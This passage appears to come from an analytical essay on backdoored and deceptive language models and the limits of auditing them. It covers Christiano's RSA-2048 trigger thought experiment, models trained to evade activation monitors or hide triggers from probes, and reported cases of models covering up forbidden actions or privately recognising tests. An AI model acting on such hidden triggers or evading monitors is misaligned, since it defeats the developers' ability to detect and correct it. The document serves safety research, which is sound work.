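In 2019, Paul Christiano proposed a thought experiment in which a deceptive model picks a puzzle that nobody can yet solve, such as finding the two prime factors of RSA-2048, a published 617-digit number. The model behaves well until it sees the solution and badly afterwards. Checking a proposed solution takes one multiplication, so the model can easily recognise the correct one, but its developers cannot show it the solution to test how it responds.

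This defeats adversarial training, in which developers search for inputs that make a model misbehave and penalise it for each one. *some thoughts about deceptive mesaoptimization*, a LessWrong post whose comments discuss the example, quotes Christiano's point that even a searcher who understands the model perfectly cannot find a bad input without factoring the number. The signature backdoor also resists such a search, but the contractor could use a key to make a trigger at any time. In this example nobody holds a key, and the trigger comes from events in the world.

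An auditor with access to the weights can respond by changing the model instead of the input. If one part of the network signals whether somebody has factored the number, the auditor can force that signal to "yes" and watch what happens. *EIS VIII* suggests using these "synthetic hallucinations" on the grounds that such a large change in behaviour probably requires a substantial mechanism inside the network.

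The LessWrong discussion raises several difficulties with this. A model could spread the check through its weights in an obfuscated form, so that no small edit flips it, and deciding whether two circuits compute the same function takes a lot of computation in general. The auditor might also reject a good model, because a model that can predict a hostile opponent's moves contains something that a small change might turn into hostile behaviour. The auditor can't penalise every model with a dangerous condition written into it either, because some conditions might never come true. For instance, researchers strongly suspect that some input makes the standard hash function SHA-512 output all zeros, but nobody has proved it.

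The post also notes that the threat is limited because once the factors are public, the developers have them too. If they test each action before the model takes it, they can show the model the factors in a simulation and catch the change in its behavior. The plan works best against developers who stop checking after training, or who learn the factors later than the model does.

For a developer with no contractor, the least plausible part of the thought experiment is how the model would acquire the check. Training examples don't contain the factors, so gradient descent neither rewards nor penalises the check. The model would have to adopt the policy through its own reasoning, as the account of deceptive alignment supposes. Once in place, the check might survive further training for the same reason that the signature circuit does, although many training methods also shrink weights that do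 nothing useful. A date or a news story could also suggest that training is over, and a model may learn to respond to either by accident, without any such reasoning. But an auditor can fake a date or a news story, whereas the thought experiment is troubling because an auditor can't supply the factors.

### Rewarding concealment

Experiments can test a weaker possibility, that training hides a behaviour from inspectors when hiding it is rewarded. In *RL-Obfuscation*, Gupta (2025) rewarded language models for evading monitors that read their activations. The models learned to evade monitors that evaluate each token separately, including some they had not trained against, but not monitors that evaluate a whole text.

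Russinovich (2026), in *What the Model Cannot See*, studied backdoored models that ignore any text inside a certain marker. Simple versions behaved as if the text were absent, but probes could still recover it from their activations. Hardened versions defeated the probes, but their attention patterns were abnormal, with the rest of the text drawing far less information from the marked passage than it does in ordinary models. Russinovich doesn't claim that hiding one sign of a backdoor must always expose another, and the main tests assume an auditor who knows or suspects what the marker is.

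In these experiments, a monitor's score changes gradually, so a model that hides slightly better earns slightly more reward, and gradient descent can improve the hiding step by step. The model can therefore learn to evade the inspectors it trains against, and sometimes closely related ones. Cryptographic undetectability is a much stronger property because it means evading every efficient inspector, including those that nobody has built yet. Training against existing monitors does not directly reward it.

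A more decisive experiment would train many models to hide a backdoor from a varied set of inspectors, and an equal number with the same concealment reward but no backdoor. The second group is an essential control because learning to hide probably leaves its own traces. A separate team that knows the training method but not the triggers would build new detectors and measure their advantage on models of increasing size. If the new detectors kept a large advantage, trained concealment would be much weaker than planted concealment. If their advantage fell towards zero as the models grew, the theorems' limits on detection would apply in practice to trained models too, even without a proof.

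The difference could also shrink if a backdoor planted in random starting weights survived ordinary training and stayed hidden. An attacker would then need to control only the random numbers at the start of a normal training run. Whether this is possible remains an open question. For backdoors that arise without an attacker, Jacob Hilton of ARC has suggested monitoring the training data and the model during training to see when the hidden behaviour enters. Developers can do this with their own models.

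## What inspecting pathways can and cannot establish

The second disagreement is about what an auditor proves by studying a network's internals. People who debate this often confuse four questions: whether the model has a backdoor, what the trigger is, what a particular component does, and whether the current input is a trigger. The theorems about undetectability mostly concern whether a model has a backdoor, whereas researchers who map pathways mostly learn what components do, often when they already know the trigger. An auditor may be able to answer one of these questions but not the others.

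| Question | Result that limits the auditor | Cases the result does not cover |
|---|---|---|
| Is the model backdoored? | For some constructions, no efficient test can tell a backdoored model from a clean one | Models that ordinary training produces |
| What is the trigger? | Nobody can forge a signature without the signing key, even with all the weights | Triggers that training has left traces of in the weights |
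| What does this component do? | Obfuscated circuits that compute the same function look alike | Components that nobody has obfuscated |
| Is this input a trigger? | No efficient defence works for every polynomial-size circuit | Efficiently learnable functions, and perhaps trained networks |

Obfuscation limits the third question less than it may seem to, because anyone can still run an obfuscated component and record its outputs.

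The first and last questions can also have different answers for the same model. ARC points out that if the model is smooth enough, averaging over noisy copies of an input could expose a trigger even if no efficient test of the model reveals the backdoor.

### An inspector's view of each construction

The designs and proofs in these papers imply what an inspector would see when looking for pathways in the constructions, although none of the papers reports such an inspection. Suppose the inspector can read every weight, run the model on any input and record every activation, but has no key and no triggered input.

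With the signature backdoor, an inspector can find the checking circuit and run it on a submitted application, but can't forge a signature to trigger the backdoor. The circuit outputs "no" on every input the inspector can make, so the inspector can find it only by examining the weights. A method that ranks units by their effect on ordinary inputs would therefore rate the override as useless.

An inspector can learn much less from the obfuscated model. The inspector can follow any gate, but the arrangement of the gates doesn't reveal whether they contain a hidden check, and the clean models in the reference distribution look just as opaque. Judging whether an input contains a trigger is easier, at least for an inspector who knows the general design. The check reads only the last few binary digits of each input number, so the inspector can replace those digits with random ones and see whether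 the answer changes. A trigger would almost certainly stop working, while such a small change rarely affects the answer for an ordinary input.

In the random Fourier network, the inspector can say exactly what every component does, but this does not help find the backdoor, which is a pattern across all the weight vectors. Goldwasser and colleagues cite earlier proofs that algorithms using only estimated averages over the vectors cannot efficiently solve problems closely related to finding this pattern. Many ways of summarising a layer use only such averages.

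Each unit of the random ReLU network contains only a little evidence of the backdoor. In the earlier example with 10,000 units, the backdoor raises the variance along a secret direction from 1 to 1.5. Even an inspector who knew that direction would get an advantage of only about 0.1 from one unit's weights. With the weights of all 10,000 units, that inspector could tell whether the network has a backdoor, but an actual inspector doesn't know the direction.

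The trigger also doesn't switch on a separate group of units, unlike the trigger in the road-sign network from 2017. About half the units are active on an ordinary input, and about the same number on a triggered one. With the trigger of length 3 from the earlier example, the active units' outputs become about 3.8 times as large, compared with about 3.2 times for a change of the same length in a clean network.

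In the compressing network, the key works because it barely changes the first layer's outputs. With a million inputs and a thousand rows, randomly raising or lowering every input by 1 typically changes each output by about 1,000. Adding the key changes each by about 0.00001 at most, if the weights have ordinary 32-bit precision. An inspector who compared activations on the original and altered inputs would find practically no difference, and patching activations from one run into the other would change nothing. A monitor that reads only activations after the first layer can't tell the two inputs apart, however well it interprets those activations.

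Bogdanov and colleagues showed that honestly trained networks of this kind also contain such vectors, so whether the model is backdoored depends on what the contractor knows. The contractor could reveal that it has a key by using it, because under the lattice assumption an honest trainer could not have found one.

### What a failed search is worth

An auditor who finds a working trigger can demonstrate it to a sceptic by running the model, but this doesn't prove that anyone planted the trigger, because clean networks have natural triggers too.

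A search that finds nothing supports a claim only about what it covered. For example, trying every vocabulary token at the start of 150 prompts can rule out a single-token trigger in that position for those prompts, but not a longer trigger. Similarly, if random testing on a million ordinary inputs produces no failures, it gives 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about three in a million, but random inputs would activate a backdoor that requires passing a 128-bit check far less often than that.

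A search that finds no backdoor can still be good evidence that the model has none. Suppose, using invented figures, that 1% of models have a trained-in backdoor, 0.1% have an undetectable one, and the rest are clean. A test catches 90% of the trained-in backdoors and wrongly flags 5% of clean models. It must also flag about 5% of the models with undetectable backdoors, because otherwise it could tell them apart from clean models. The table applies the test to 100,000 models.

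| Type of model | Before the test | Flagged | Passed | Share of all passed models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained-in backdoor | 1,000 | 900 | 100 | 0.11% |
| Undetectable backdoor | 100 | 5 | 95 | 0.10% |
| Clean | 98,900 | 4,945 | 93,955 | 99.79% |

Passing the test lowers the chance of a backdoor of either kind from 1.1% to about 0.2%, but only by making a trained-in backdoor less likely. Passing a second test of the same quality, with errors independent of the first, would reduce the chance of a trained-in backdoor to about 0.01% and leave the chance of an undetectable one at 0.10%. No amount of further testing would lower that second figure. To lower it, the client would have to control how the contractor makes the model, for instance by supplying the random numbers.

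The benefit also depends on whether the 90% detection rate holds for the backdoors that attackers use. If the developers measured it on crude test backdoors and the test detects only 30% of better-hidden ones, 700 of the 1,000 trained-in backdoors pass. A model that passes then has about a 0.74% chance of containing one, not much below the original 1%.

### Proving that users' data stay separate

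An auditor can sometimes prove that a fault is absent by choosing a narrower property than "no backdoor". One such property is that each user's answer should depend only on that user's request. This matters because online services that run large models process several users' requests together in a batch to use their hardware efficiently.

In *Architectural Backdoors for Within-Batch Data Stealing and Model Inference Manipulation* (2025), Küchler, Petrov and colleagues from ETH Zurich and Google DeepMind showed that someone who can edit a model's architecture can break the separation between users whose requests are processed in the same batch. A trigger in the attacker's prompt then lets the attacker read or replace another user's answer. The researchers also built a checker that can prove a model has no such leak.

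The checker gives each user in the batch a number and follows these numbers through every operation in the model. For each value, it records the lowest and highest number among the users whose data could have influenced it:

- A value that depends only on user 2 has the record (2, 2).
- Multiplying it by a weight, which belongs to no user, leaves the record at (2, 2).
- Adding a value that depends on user 5 changes the record to (2, 5). The two numbers differ, so data from different users may have mixed.

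Later operations can only lower the first number or raise the second, so a mixed record stays mixed. The model passes if every output carries only the number of the user who will receive it. Because two numbers per value are enough, the checker doesn't have to store a full list of users for each of the many values in a large model.

The checker records every route by which data could cross between users, whether or not any known input sends data along it, so it doesn't need to find a trigger. It should therefore catch even a leak guarded by a signature, which no outsider could activate. But it can also reject harmless models. For example, the result of subtracting another user's value from itself would still carry that user's number, even though the result is always zero. An auditor can accept some false alarms if honest developers can easily build models that pass.

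Küchler and colleagues ran the checker on 1,680 model files from the public repository Hugging Face. It proved that 361 were free of leaks and found leaks in 269. It reached neither conclusion for the rest. For example, the checker can't handle a file containing an operation for which it has no rule.

The leaks were unintentional and came from an operation that rounds numbers to 8 bits to save memory and time. This operation sets its rounding scale from the smallest and largest values in the batch. If all values lie between 0 and 1, the rounding steps are about 0.004. If another user's request produces a value of 10, the steps widen to about 0.04 for everyone. Küchler and colleagues think this leak may be hard to exploit, but finding it shows that the checker can detect faults nobody planted.

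Each proof covers only one set of input sizes, so a service has to check every version it runs or it could miss a backdoor that activates at another size. The proof assumes that other software turns the model file into running code faithfully, and it doesn't cover information leaked through timing. It also wouldn't expose the backdoor in the loan story, where a customer's trigger changes only that customer's own result.

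### How auditors describe their tools

AI developers now make fairly modest claims for interpretability, the study of what happens inside a network. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic's team used to focus on fully understanding networks' mechanisms, which has proved difficult, and now focuses on work that could improve safety within 18 months. Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, describe their Google DeepMind team's similar move away from "ambitious reverse-engineering".

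Anthropic made the change partly because newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than the company's earlier models, so monitors that read only written reasoning may miss more. Anthropic also needs to explain incidents in which its models attacked real computer systems or tried to cover up forbidden actions. In these investigations, the researchers already have the input that preceded the bad behaviour, so they can examine what the model's components did with it without first searching for a trigger.

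Some of the new tools translate activations into text. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) train two language models together, one to describe an activation in words and the other to reconstruct the activation from that description. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, these descriptions revealed cases in which the model represented its situation as a test without mentioning this in its output. The researchers checked these findings with independent methods. In a benchmark where AI agents investigate a deliberately misaligned model, agents with this tool did better than agents with baseline methods, and could succeed even without the model's training data.

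The training rewards accurate reconstruction and does not directly reward faithful descriptions. A description could therefore omit a signal with little loss of reconstruction accuracy if the signal makes up only a tiny part of the activation. The tool also cannot describe a triggered activation until somebody submits a trigger. Lindsey reports that Anthropic already uses monitors based on tools that turn activations into text, but that they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence.

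Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "very unlikely" that a model has unknown severe misalignment affecting its behaviour generally. It supports this with four claims, each based on different evidence, that use the weaker terms "unlikely" or "somewhat unlikely". Together they support a stronger claim only if they would fail for different reasons, just as a second test adds little if it misses the same backdoors as the first. For misalignment that appears only in certain contexts, which is more like a backdoor, the report mainly claims that the expected harm is low, not that such misalignment is unlikely to exist. It also acknowledges that some forms may be harder to find and more harmful than Anthropic expects.

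METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed this part of Anthropic's case in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026). The reviewers agreed as a best guess that the risk of catastrophic harm was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited rather than because the safeguards or alignment training were strong. They called Anthropic's evidence "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect the risk if it were higher.

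Jurkovic and colleagues based their review only on Anthropic's internal version of its risk report, so they judged the company's argument and did not inspect the models themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, but it was published without redactions. The reviewers' agreement depends mainly on the models' limited capabilities, so it would not carry over to a more capable model, even one that passed the same audit.
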